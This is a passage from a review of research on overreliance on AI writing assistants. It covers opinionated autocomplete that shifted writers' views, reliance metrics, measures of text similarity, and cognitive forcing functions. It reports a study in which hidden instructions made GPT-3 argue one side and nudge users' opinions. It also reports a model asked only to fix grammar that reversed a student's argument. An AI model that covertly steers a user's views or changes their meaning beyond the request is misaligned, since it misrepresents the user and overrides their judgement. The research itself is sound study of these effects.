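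The amount people wrote about each topic followed a similar pattern. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6 per cent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 per cent of the text in the essays written with it. Writers typed about half of that text themselves. Across all topics and both versions of the assistant, a topic's frequency in the suggestions accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in its frequency in the essays, and 51 per cent of the variation in its frequency in the text writers typed themselves.

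These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. It continued what people had already typed, so someone who had begun a sentence about addiction was more likely to see a suggestion about addiction. Addiction is also an obvious subject for an essay on social media. Comparing the groups is a better test because the assistants were assigned at random. Writers with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than writers without an assistant, and those with the favourable assistant devoted more to global connections and to friends and family. But these comparisons include suggestions that writers accepted, so the evidence that suggestions also influenced what people typed themselves rests on the correlations and the 19 interviews. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal.

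### Effects on opinions

Jakesch and colleagues originally collected the logs in an experiment on whether an opinionated assistant changes what people say and believe. They asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third had no assistant, a third had one that argued for social media, and a third had one that argued against it. The researchers inserted hidden instructions into the text they sent to GPT-3, including one just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise its suggestions tended to match the views of writers who argued strongly for the other side. Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence of the finished posts.

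Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those without an assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Both shifts were about half a standard deviation, even though writers accepted only 11.5 per cent of their sentences whole from the assistant.

A survey after the task asked people for their own opinion. Of those who had written without an assistant, 35 per cent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable one. The shifts in opinion were about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, so they were much smaller than the shifts in writing. Some people may have let through sentences they didn't quite believe because it was convenient. Those who finished in under 160 seconds did show a larger shift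 in their writing than those who took four to six minutes, though the slower writers shifted too. (People chose their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have had firmer views.)

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that good arguments from the assistant fully explain why people's views changed, because arguments should have worked gradually and the posts differed from the first sentence onwards. They suggest that people may partly infer what they think from what they have just written. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations very well, since one good argument at the start could also affect every sentence after it. It covered one topic in one sitting, and the researchers thought the change in opinion was probably temporary.

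### No alarm and no visible failure

A writer who has drifted towards an assistant's opinion gets no clear sign that this has happened, because the finished post reads well and the writer agrees with it. The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, by contrast, found out that they had relied on the GPS for too long when the ship hit a shoal.

Few people in the experiment noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Only 10 per cent of those who already shared its opinion thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed with it, 30 per cent thought so, and more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. About a third of those who shared its opinion thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about a fifth of those who did not share it.

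The interviewed writers likewise felt in full control. When explaining why they were comfortable accepting text, they mentioned that they could reject any suggestion and change any sentence later. One said the assistant had not influenced them because they had turned down some of its suggestions. Another could see from the replay that the post had moved away from a neutral position, but didn't mind because they could always have changed it back.

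The writers were right that they had the final say over every sentence, but they didn't control which ideas the assistant showed them, and could choose only among those and their own. Bhat and colleagues compare this to the way news organisations influence which issues people consider important. A writer may make a series of reasonable decisions about individual sentences and still end up with an essay they would not otherwise have written. In the older account of misuse, by contrast, an operator makes a bad decision about something the machine offers.

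It is uncertain how often this happens with ordinary assistants. The researchers chose an assistant that was openly one-sided and made frequent suggestions to make its effects easy to see, and they say this may exaggerate how common the effects are. An assistant with no hidden instructions still has to choose which points to suggest, but its choices would vary more. GPT-3 is also far weaker than the models people were using in 2026. A better model might follow the writer's meaning more closely and so cause less drift, or it might write so well that people question it even less.

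### Confidence and checking at work

Both of these studies observed people writing a short post for pay. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) instead asked 319 knowledge workers, all of whom used generative AI at least once a week, about their real jobs. They collected 936 examples of tasks the workers had used it for, including emails and reports but also computer code and requests for advice. For each task, the workers rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves on five-point scales, and said whether they had thought critically.

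They said that they had in about 59 per cent of the examples. The more confident people were in the AI's ability to do a task, the less often they reported critical thinking, with each extra point on the scale roughly halving the odds. Confidence in their own ability went the other way, and each point raised the odds by about 30 per cent. This fits the idea that people compare a machine with themselves when deciding whether to rely on it. General trust in generative AI had no detectable effect once the researchers took confidence in the particular task into account, which fits Lee and See's point about the specificity of trust. (The two Lees are different people.)

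People gave reasons for not thinking critically that a human-factors researcher would recognize. Some trusted the AI with simple tasks, some thought the task too trivial to need critical thought, and some had no time. Others did not know enough about the subject to judge the AI's answer, and a few said checking was someone else's job.

All of this evidence is self-reported, which is a serious weakness. Lee and colleagues say that people find it hard to observe their own critical thinking, so they asked about actions that reflect it, such as checking a source. If the writers in the other studies are typical, people may also fail to notice an influence that more thinking would have revealed. The direction of causation is also unclear. Confidence in the AI may make people careless, but someone who has checked its summaries fifty times and found them accurate has good reason to be confident and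 to check less.

According to the survey, a person who uses AI text without editing it may still have thought carefully about whether to edit it. An unedited suggestion in a log therefore doesn't prove that the writer was careless. Also, not every lapse in critical thinking is overreliance in the strict sense, since people sometimes settle for an answer that is correct but mediocre. Settling for mediocre text may be the more common problem in writing.

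### Whether "accept all" is automation abuse

One respondent, a sales representative, had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, and so had little time to consider what the AI produced. Blaming only the worker seems unfair. This may be closer to what Parasuraman and Riley call automation abuse, in which designers and managers automate work without properly considering how that affects human performance.

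The "accept all" button might be another example. Suppose an AI system proposes forty changes to a report and preselects a button that accepts all of them. Thirty-eight of them fix commas and spelling, but two change "may reduce costs" to "reduces costs". A writer who presses the button in a hurry has claimed savings that nobody has demonstrated.

This could reasonably be called abuse. When an AI system finds and words the changes, the writer is left only to judge them, which is the kind of leftover role Parasuraman and Riley had in mind. The role is also awkward, since people have to monitor a system that designers brought in because it was supposed to do the job better, as Hollnagel and Dekker note in summarising Bainbridge. The preselected button then encourages the writer to skip the judging too, though the report still carries the writer's name.

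However, the writer can still open the list and go through it, so pressing the button is voluntary, which the original scheme calls *use*. It is also sensible for the thirty-eight small corrections. Whether offering the button is abuse depends on what the designers considered, which nobody can tell from the button itself. If a company had tested it and found that people reliably caught changes of meaning before pressing it, it would be hard to call it abuse.

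An "accept all" button is better described as abuse when it is the default and the list mixes changes of meaning with spelling corrections, or when a manager sets deadlines that people can meet only by pressing it. Making acceptance easy is not enough to make it abuse. None of these researchers tested such a button, but the interviewed writers treated inline suggestions as a default even though they had to press a key to accept them, so a real default would probably influence writers more.

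The label affects who should fix the problem. A designer could separate the two kinds of change, and a manager could allow time to read them. Requiring the sales representative to give a reason for every accepted sentence would not change the quota.

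## What counts as misuse when no text is the correct one

To count misuse, an experimenter needs a rule for when accepting a suggestion was a mistake. Automation research has produced more than one rule, and they can give different counts for the same person doing the same task.

### Three definitions

Most experimenters count it as misuse when a person accepts wrong output. Dzindolet and colleagues say people misuse an aid if they rely on it when ignoring it would have produced a better result. Lee and See define misuse as inadvertently violating the automation's critical assumptions, as the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did.

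Suppose that someone answers 100 history questions with an AI system that gets 90 of them right. They would get 60 right on their own, and they can't tell which of the system's answers are wrong. If they accept every answer, the 10 wrong ones are cases of misuse by the usual rule. By Dzindolet's rule, none are, because the person would have got 30 fewer right without the system. By Lee and See's rule, it depends on the questions. If 20 of them were about events more recent than the system's training texts, the person misused it on all 20, including any it got right.

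Only the rule about wrong output requires a correct answer. Dzindolet's rule requires a way to tell which of two results is better, so it works even when many results are acceptable. For example, a charity could send half its donors a letter with an opening written by AI and the other half the same letter with an opening written by its director. If the director's opening brings in more money, using the AI's was misuse under Dzindolet's rule, even though neither opening is the correct one.

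Applying Lee and See's definition of misuse requires knowing what assumptions the aid depends on. The assistant in Bhat and colleagues' interviews continued whatever the writer had typed, which works well only if that text shows what the writer wants to say next. A writer who has paused because they don't yet know what they think violates that assumption, however good the suggestion is.

Neither definition is easy to apply to writing. Few people can compare a finished text with the one they would have written unaided, and the charity can do so only because it writes to thousands of donors. Developers seldom list the assumptions built into their assistants. The word "inadvertently" also excludes the student who knowingly hands in an inferior AI summary.

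### Scoring reliance when answers exist

Where there is a correct answer, researchers have worked out fairly exact ways of scoring reliance. An obvious method is to count how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this mixes reliance with coincidence, because a person who gives the same answer as the AI may have been going to give it anyway. They therefore have people answer once alone, show them the advice, and let them answer again. They ignore cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two rates from the rest:

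$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{times the person switched to the right advice}}{\text{times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{times the person kept their right answer}}{\text{times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong}}$$

Both would be 1 for a perfect user. A low score for AI reliance indicates disuse, and a low score for self-reliance indicates misuse.

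Schemmer and colleagues tested this with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose 16 reviews so that the AI judged half of them correctly. When people saw the AI's advice without an explanation, they switched to it only 30 per cent of the time when they were wrong and it was right. They kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Disuse was therefore much more common than misuse. When the words that had influenced the AI were highlighted, people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice 39 per cent of the time, an increase of borderline statistical significance. Highlighting barely changed how often they kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

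*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in earlier results. People with an AI's help often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the AI more. Yet researchers trace most of the loss to wrong advice that people accepted, which by the usual rule means that they followed the AI too much.

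Their solution begins with the *reliance level*, the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

$$\gamma = \Pr(a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H})$$

Here *a* is the final answer, *y* with the superscript AI is the AI's answer, and *y* with the superscript H is the person's own. Guo and colleagues compare this level of reliance with the level an ideal decision-maker would show, given the same information and weighing it perfectly. A person over-relies if their level is above the ideal and under-relies if it is below. This is close to Dzindolet's definition, since the ideal level is the one that gives the best results.

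An invented example shows how they separate two sources of loss. A person and an AI system disagree about whether 100 details in a report are correct, so one of them is right each time. Sixty of the details are dates and 40 are names. The AI is right about 90 per cent of the dates and 25 per cent of the names. Always following the AI gives 64 right answers, and never following it gives 36. An ideal decision-maker follows it on dates and ignores it on names, and gets 84. Combining the person's and the AI's judgments can therefore add 20 right answers compared with always following the AI.

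Suppose a real person follows the AI on 80 of the details and gets 68 right. The ideal was to follow it on 60, so this person over-relies. Someone who also followed the AI on 80 details, but chose the best 80, would get 74 right.

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{84 - 74}{20} = 0.5 \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{74 - 68}{20} = 0.3$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues think the remedies may differ. People who misjudge the system's overall accuracy could learn what it is, while people who have the information but don't process it may need better incentives or an interface that makes them think.

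Researchers have not agreed on how to measure reliance, even for tasks like these. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, describes several competing views of how to assess it and reports little research on whether they are valid across different kinds of task.

An experimenter applying these formulas to writing would lack most of the inputs. The formulas require the person's own answer from before the advice, but an inline suggestion tends to arrive before the writer has a sentence. Collecting a full draft beforehand would supply one, but would make it a study of revision. The formulas also depend on identifying when the person and the AI disagree, which is hard because two sentences making the same point will nearly always differ in wording. Most importantly, they require a score for the result. Guo and colleagues' framework could in principle use a score from a panel of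 readers or a teacher's marks, but someone would first have to decide what the panel or the teacher should reward.

### Errors that anyone can check

The least controversial approach is to judge only the parts of a text that have a right answer, such as dates, quotations and references. By this standard, a writer misuses an AI system by accepting its errors and disuses it by rejecting a correct suggestion.

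Invented references are the best-documented case. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, examined 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Two-thirds of the references were completely fabricated, and most of the others attached some false details to a real work. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

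Invented references are good examples of misuse because nobody wants to cite a paper that doesn't exist. But they are an incomplete measure of how people use AI. A published paper doesn't show how many sound references its authors took from an AI system or how many they refused, so it can't reveal disuse. Ansari attributes papers with one or two invented references to minimal use of AI, and those with four or more to heavy reliance. But authors who rely heavily on AI and check nearly everything would also end up with one or two. Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by planting errors in the suggestions, because they then know what each writer saw.

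A larger gap is that a text can be free of false statements and still say something its writer doesn't think.

### The writer's own aims and views

In a 2021 essay on self-driving cars, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, later gave the essay to Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, and asked it to correct the grammar. Haiku's version said that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's main reason, and it removed the "perhaps". Fact-checking the new sentence would not reveal a mistake, because it states an opinion, but that opinion is no longer the student's.

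If the standard is the writer's own aims and views, misuse is accepting text that misstates what the writer means or omits something they wanted to say. Disuse is rejecting wording that would have expressed their meaning better. A likely example is someone writing in a second language who rejects the idiom they were looking for because it came from a machine.

To apply this standard, a researcher has to find out what the writer thinks. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an AI system however they liked. Extensive use was associated with an increase of nearly 70 per cent in essays that stayed neutral on the question. The heavy users were also significantly more likely to say that the result was less creative and not in their own voice. Many of them may have failed to say what they meant, but for others a neutral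 essay could be quite accurate. Participants decided for themselves how much to use the system, and those with no firm view on money and happiness may have been the readiest to let the AI write the essay.

Asking people whether a text is theirs is not a simple test, because they may think it belongs to an AI and still not name the AI as an author. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, had 30 people produce postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Each person wrote one card unaided, changed up to 30 words of an AI-written card, picked one of three AI-written cards, and received one they could not change. They then posted the cards on a website, where they filled in the author's name. When asked who each text should belong to, they leaned towards the AI for all three kinds of AI-written card, and being able to edit or choose made no reliable difference.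 Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI as an author.

In a second study, 96 people received finished postcards and chose the author from a menu that included the AI. This time 71 named the AI. The design also differed in other ways, but the form of the question probably accounts for much of the change. When Draxler and colleagues told the same people that a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the text, 79 credited a ghostwriter.

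A signature is therefore weak evidence that the writer regards a text as their own. The feeling of ownership is also an imperfect guide, because a person can be happy to send a message they don't feel they wrote. One participant opposed compulsory labels, arguing that AI "is really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". By this standard, there was no misuse if the card expressed what the writer wanted to say, no matter who chose the words.

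A more serious difficulty is that the assistant can change writers' views. Some people who wrote with Jakesch and colleagues' one-sided assistant held different opinions afterwards, so their agreement with the finished text is partly a result of using it. A researcher would have to record people's views before showing them any suggestions, and many writers have no settled view at that point. Agreement may also make people less careful. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers with different values, cites earlier evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion scrutinise its reasoning less.

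### The purpose of the task

A teacher who sets an essay on the causes of the First World War wants the student to think, so an AI suggestion that is accurate and matches the student's views can still defeat the purpose. By this standard, misuse is relying on AI in a way that undermines the purpose of the task. Disuse is refusing help that would have served that purpose, as when a student spends an evening formatting a bibliography by hand and so never gets to the argument.

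Researchers have studied learning more than any other purpose. The best-known experiment is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released in 2025. They divided 54 people into three equal groups that wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. After three sessions, 18 people from the ChatGPT and no-help groups returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without help and vice versa.

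The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. According to Kosmyna and colleagues, these effects did not fully disappear when people went back to writing alone. They called this "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, think the results should be interpreted more cautiously. They calculate that the design needed about 159 people, and some comparisons between essay topics relied on only two to four essays per group. The analysis of brain activity involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the original researchers didn't clearly explain how they corrected for running so many. The brain measure counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, so a low count doesn't show that a group's brains were less active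 overall.

Their objections to the behavioural results matter more for writing. Quoting a sentence from one's essay tests memory for wording, and people could well fail while understanding the argument. They would naturally remember fewer sentences if they composed fewer. The search-engine group quoted as well as the unaided group, which doesn't fit the idea that handing over more of the work steadily increases the debt. The original paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other on which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. That leaves little support for a lasting effect, although the ChatGPT group clearly quoted less well in the earlier sessions.

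In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, also from 2025, Yizhou Fan and colleagues measured both how much students' essays improved and how much the students learned. They randomly assigned 117 university students to work on an essay with ChatGPT, a human expert, a set of writing-analytics tools or no extra help. The students with ChatGPT improved their essays the most, but they did not gain significantly more knowledge of the subject than the others and were no better at applying it elsewhere. Refusing ChatGPT was therefore disuse if the purpose was a good essay, but if the purpose was to learn the subject, a student who refused it lost nothing that the researchers could detect.

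Some evidence of actual harm comes from outside essay-writing. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on AI use, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and there was a lasting drop in their scores on supervised tests of what they remembered.

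Someone has to decide what the writing is for, and teacher and student may disagree. Most writing outside education, such as a hotel manager's reply to a complaint, has a purpose other than the writer's intellectual growth.

### Sameness across many writers

The standards so far apply to one writer at a time. But suggestions that are harmless in each text can still do damage if thousands of people accept similar ones, because their writing becomes more alike.

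The essay on self-driving cars is one of 86 that university students wrote and then revised after an expert commented on them. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the same comments to three language models from different companies. They then converted each version into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The students' own revisions had shifted the meaning slightly and in various directions. All three models shifted it further and in much the same direction as each other, even when instructed to make minimal edits.

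Asking a model to keep the writer's style seems to help only partly. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how models rewrite personal stories, such instructions made the changes smaller but mostly left their direction the same. The models embellished less but still tended to remove contractions and the word "I".

In both studies, though, researchers accepted all of the model's changes. Real writers would have rejected some, and different writers might have rejected different ones, so the studies show how similar the model's suggestions are, but not how similar the published texts would be.

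By this standard, misuse is accepting text that makes a body of writing more uniform than it should be. It is hard to blame on any one writer, since no single writer causes the uniformity and each may be better off for accepting. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study in which scientists who used AI produced more papers and received more citations, while science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. Disuse is even harder to define. It would have to mean refusing help where uniformity is useful, as in safety notices and medical records.

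### Where the standards conflict

| Standard | Misuse | Disuse |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable errors | Letting an AI error through | Rejecting a sound correction |
| The writer's aims and views | Accepting text that says what one does not mean | Rejecting words that would have said it better |
| Purpose of the task | Accepting help that defeats the purpose | Refusing help that would serve it |
| Sameness across writers | Accepting text that makes many people's writing too alike | Refusing help where uniformity is useful |

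Suppose a nurse drafts a clumsy paragraph in his second language about the care of elderly patients, and an AI system offers a clear, error-free version that says exactly what he meant. If the paragraph is for a leaflet for patients' families, he should accept the suggestion, and rejecting it would be disuse by every standard except perhaps sameness, which hardly matters in a leaflet. If the paragraph is for a course in academic English, accepting the suggestion is misuse by the standard of purpose, though it is still good use by the standards of accuracy and his own views. If the paragraph is for a collection of personal accounts by nurses, the clear version may remove the voice that the editors wanted from him.

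In each case the purpose of the text determines how much the other standards matter, which is a reason to settle the purpose before choosing a measure to suit it. It also means that an interface can't reduce misuse in general. One that leads people to reject more suggestions might help students on the course but serve patients' families worse, even if the writers behaved the same way in both cases.

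### Measuring similarity instead

A researcher can measure how much of the AI's text ends up in the writer's before deciding what counts as misuse. Vitor Welzel and Nicholas Vincent of Simon Fraser University do this in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, using four measures of text similarity.

*Jaccard similarity* is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. "Loyalty blinded Bob" and "Bob was blinded by loyalty" share three words out of five, so they score 0.6. "His devotion kept him from seeing" shares no words with "Loyalty blinded Bob" and scores 0, though the idea is the same. A writer who borrows an idea and rewords it thoroughly will therefore appear to have worked independently.

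To measure what they call *structural* similarity, Welzel and Vincent reduce each word to its dictionary form and label it with its part of speech, so that "blinded" and "blinds" both count as the verb "blind". They then turn each text into a list of weights for these labeled words and compare the lists using cosine similarity, a standard measure that is higher when the weights are more alike. Despite the name, this is closer to a refined comparison of vocabulary than to a test of whether two essays make their points in the same order.

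The *meaning* measure applies the same formula to embeddings, so "devotion" could in principle score as similar to "loyalty". *Sentiment match* compares the texts by whether their sentences are positive, negative or neutral.

The experiment used O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", in which Bob waits for his old friend Jimmy at a spot they agreed on two decades earlier. Jimmy has become a policeman, and Bob is wanted by the police. The 47 participants each did two tasks, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. In the analytical task, they judged whether Bob was wise to wait, and the suggestion was a complete answer. In the creative task, they rewrote the ending from Jimmy's point of view, and the suggestion was a five-point outline.

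People writing about the same story will use some of the same words even if they haven't seen any AI text. To get a baseline for this overlap, Welzel and Vincent also compared the unaided responses with the suggestion for that task, which those writers had never seen.

| Similarity to the suggestion | Without AI | With AI | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (Jaccard) | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
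| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

All four scores rose, but the increase in the meaning score was not statistically significant. That score was 0.676, compared with 0.642 for people who had seen no suggestions, so a high score alone does not show wholesale borrowing. The rise in the vocabulary score was small, equivalent to three more shared words if a response and the suggestion had 200 distinct words between them.

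The *p* column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the suggestion had no effect. Running four tests makes it more likely that at least one will fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Welzel and Vincent, who describe the tests as exploratory, did not correct for this. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125, and only the result for sentiment would pass.

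The complete answer had much more effect than the outline. In the analytical task, vocabulary, structure and sentiment all moved significantly towards the suggestion, while in the creative task only sentiment did. But the experiment can't separate the form of help from the kind of task, because everyone who received a complete answer was doing analysis and everyone who received an outline was writing fiction. It therefore doesn't show that assistants should offer outlines. A scene from a story is also bound to share less wording with five bullet points than one argument shares with another.

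The participants' own reports suggest the opposite. The groups were nearly equal in size, yet 22 people said they had used the outline and only 15 the complete answer. Among all those who used a suggestion, more mentioned taking direction from it than wording. A writer might well take the whole plan of a scene from an outline while using few of the outline's words, and these measures would mostly miss that.

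Welzel and Vincent measured the incorporation of AI output into a writer's text, which they call *adoption* rather than overreliance. They had checked that the suggestions contained no errors, so no writer could accept an incorrect one. They did not assess whether the suggestions made the responses better or worse, or whether writers learned less. They consider adoption a concern when it goes against the purpose of the task or misrepresents the writer's views, two of the standards above. They are also concerned about writers not realising how much the AI has influenced them, and they built an editor that displays similarity scores during writing to make writers aware of this influence.

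The scores don't reliably identify disuse either. A low score could come from a writer who had a better idea than the AI's, or from one who was struggling but refused on principle to read a good suggestion.

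## Forcing a pause in decisions that have right answers

Most experiments on making people think before they accept AI output avoid having to define misuse by using tasks with right answers, such as solving a maze or deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Researchers can then count how many mistakes a pause prevents and how many it causes.

### Fast and slow thinking

The usual argument for a pause comes from *dual-process theory*, best known from the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. People make decisions in two ways, according to this theory. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful. People use System 1 for most everyday decisions, and it usually serves them well. Experts use it too, as when a doctor recognises a disease at a glance. But rules of thumb fail in predictable ways. A doctor who has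 seen ten cases of flu in a morning may diagnose an eleventh without considering other illnesses.

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes cognitive bias as an important source of diagnostic error that is difficult to teach doctors about. Medical schools can warn students about common biases in advance. A *cognitive forcing function* instead interrupts doctors while they are making the decision, for example with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or an instruction to rule out a particular alternative.

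Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They cite medical studies in which interruptions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching did. Explanations can help people spot bad AI advice, as designers had hoped, only if people think about each one. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

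According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, a team at the Wharton School has proposed adding artificial cognition to the two-system theory as a third system, because people now often let AI structure their thoughts and decisions. In either version of the theory, a forcing function is supposed to get people to do more of the thinking themselves.

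### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each meal, people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten ingredients.

The researchers simulated the AI to be right 75 per cent of the time about which ingredient to remove. Its mistakes came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Given a plate of rice, chicken and broccoli, for example, it might overlook the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli.

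Some people had no AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. (In one version, they also saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure.) The three forcing designs held back the same suggestion and explanation:

- *On demand*: people had to click a button to see them.
- *Update*: people made their own decision first, then saw them and could change their answer.
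- *Wait*: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

People sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, so a button to request it might make them more receptive. Deciding before they see the AI's answer should stop them from anchoring on it. Waiting for the answer gives them time to form a guess, which they can then compare with the explanation.

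None of the three designs required a written reason, so the meal experiment is no evidence that making people justify each acceptance works. Later accounts often misdescribe the designs. Communications of the ACM's news article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* mentions a checklist and a timer that stops people from answering too quickly, but the 30-second wait delayed the AI's suggestion, not the person's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes a requirement to consider why the suggestion might be wrong. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes people seeing the explanation before the recommendation, but they had to wait for both. The original paper mentions checklists and ruling out alternatives only as examples of forcing functions in general.

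| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Followed its choice of ingredient to remove | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Got the whole decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **On all questions** | | | |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got the whole decision right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

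Forcing a pause clearly reduced misuse when people chose which ingredient to remove. But people with no AI were right almost twice as often on these questions as people in the forcing conditions, so wrong suggestions still hurt accuracy a lot. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so it's unclear which one a designer should copy.

The result is weaker for the whole decision, where people counted as following the AI only if they also chose its replacement. By this measure, forcing reduced overreliance from 30 to 26 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Many people evidently took the AI's advice about what to remove but chose their own replacement. The amount of misuse an experimenter finds can therefore depend on whether partly following a suggestion counts as misuse.

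Forcing also didn't improve performance over all the questions, and the averages in the table suggest why. They imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with immediate advice and about 67 per cent with forcing. In 100 questions, people would get about five more right answers with forcing on the 25 that the AI got wrong, and about four fewer on the 75 that the AI got right.

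Forcing a pause seems to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The gap between how often they accepted each grew from about 8 percentage points to about 19, though these are rough figures worked out from rounded averages. Most of the suggestions were good, so a small increase in disuse cancelled out most of the benefit. Leaving aside the extra time, forcing a pause was worthwhile if following a bad suggestion does more harm than missing a good one.

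It is also unclear whether forcing worked by making people think. People in the on-demand condition could avoid following a wrong suggestion by never asking to see it, and the main results combine this condition with the other two designs. Fischer and Schraffenberger point out in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that researchers have no simple way to measure how much people engage with such decisions. They propose a questionnaire, which would help only if people can tell how hard they were thinking.

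### Who likes forcing, and who benefits

People in the meal experiment rated on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often. The average was 3.13 without AI, 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with immediate advice. Ratings for forcing and immediate advice didn't differ significantly on this question or on trust. People found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice, but not more difficult to use. The statement in Communications of the ACM that participants disliked the interventions is therefore too strong.

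Buçinca and colleagues found a trade-off, but the evidence is mainly correlational. The more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. They may have disliked the systems that made them work harder. Catching the AI's mistakes may also have made people like and trust it less.

The researchers also used a four-item questionnaire to measure *need for cognition*, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split people into high and low groups. In the high group, forcing reduced the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77 to 57 per cent. In the low group, the share fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which was not significant. Forcing also significantly increased the number of fully correct decisions when the AI was wrong, but only in the high group. Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing functions would mostly help people who already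 do well.

The evidence for this reasonable worry is weaker than it looks. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly raised the share of people who chose the right ingredient in both groups, by 21 percentage points in the high group and 17 in the low group. A significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ.

Another surprise is that, with immediate advice, the people who enjoyed thinking followed the AI's mistakes more often than the others did. The others were no better at finding the right ingredient, but they much more often chose one that was neither correct nor suggested by the AI. A low rate of overreliance can therefore reflect carelessness as well as good judgement.

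Later evidence on need for cognition is mixed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a paper on adjusting an AI's help to each user, singles out the trait as particularly relevant, citing earlier work in which people high in it made better decisions and gained more from forcing. In an experiment described in Communications of the ACM, Beijing Normal University researchers observed 1,000 students using ChatGPT and found that a general willingness to think mattered more than a wish to check whether a particular claim was accurate. But Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with high and low need for cognition who made loan decisions with AI explanations.

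### When checking is worth the effort

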